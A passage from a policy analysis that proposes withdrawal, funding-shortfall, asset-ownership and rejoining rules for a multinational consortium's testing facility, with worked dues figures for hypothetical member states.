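Treaties usually make a departing state wait a year or two before its exit takes effect, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that the state must keep paying dues in the meantime. Debre and Dijkstra found that withdrawal clauses made no visible difference to whether an organization survived. The case for including such a clause in the consortium's agreement is therefore that it brings in one more year of money and gives the staff time to adjust.

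A state that gave notice by 31 December would leave at the end of the following year. If A gave notice, it would owe $3 million for that year and keep its test slots and its vote on current work, but it would lose its vote on the next budget, which it would not be paying for. Because so many bodies shut down in their early years, the agreement could also bar any member from giving notice during the first four years. A longer notice period would bring in more money but might deter a parliament from joining.

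The facility can't rely on A's promise to pay for the notice year if A is angry. The members could treat the reserve as a joint deposit, crediting each member in proportion to its dues, so A's share would be $1.5 million. A would get this back a year after leaving if it had paid everything it owed and the reserve still held the money. If A had not paid, it would lose its deposit, and the facility would be short by $1.5 million instead of $3 million.

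The remaining members' bills should not rise automatically. Replacing A's $3 million would add a third to every other member's dues, raising B's from $3 million to $4 million and H's from $50,000 to about $67,000. A rule could limit the first-year increase to 10%, or $900,000 in total, and require the board to cover the rest by cutting the programme or drawing on the reserve. C and D would then know what staying would cost when they are most likely to consider leaving.

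The facility should own the software, the test sets and the records of past results, whichever state paid for them. A departing state could take copies of the tasks and tools it had helped to build, as members can under the publishing rules, but the facility would keep the right to use them. Without that right, the facility could lose its only fraud test in H's language when H left. The departing state would have to destroy its copies of secret test sets, and the facility would replace any tasks that the state's officials had been able to read. The facility would also delete or return developers' confidential data under its contracts with them. Staff from the departing state should keep their jobs, since they work for the facility and not for their government.

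Rejoining should be easy, since two in five departing states eventually return. A returning member should pay its old debts and the current year's dues but nothing for the years it was away. It could regain its vote after the first full payment.

The agreement should also describe what happens if the facility loses most of its funding. If income stayed below $10 million for two years, the members would have to choose between closing the facility and suspending its work. During a suspension, five people to maintain the tools and records would cost $900,000 a year, and a small secure office would cost $300,000. An untouched reserve would pay for both for five years, which is long enough for a government to change its mind. If the members closed the facility, its tools and test sets would go to a successor named in the agreement. Until that transfer, two members other than the host should hold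 encrypted copies, which nobody could open without the consent of at least three governments.
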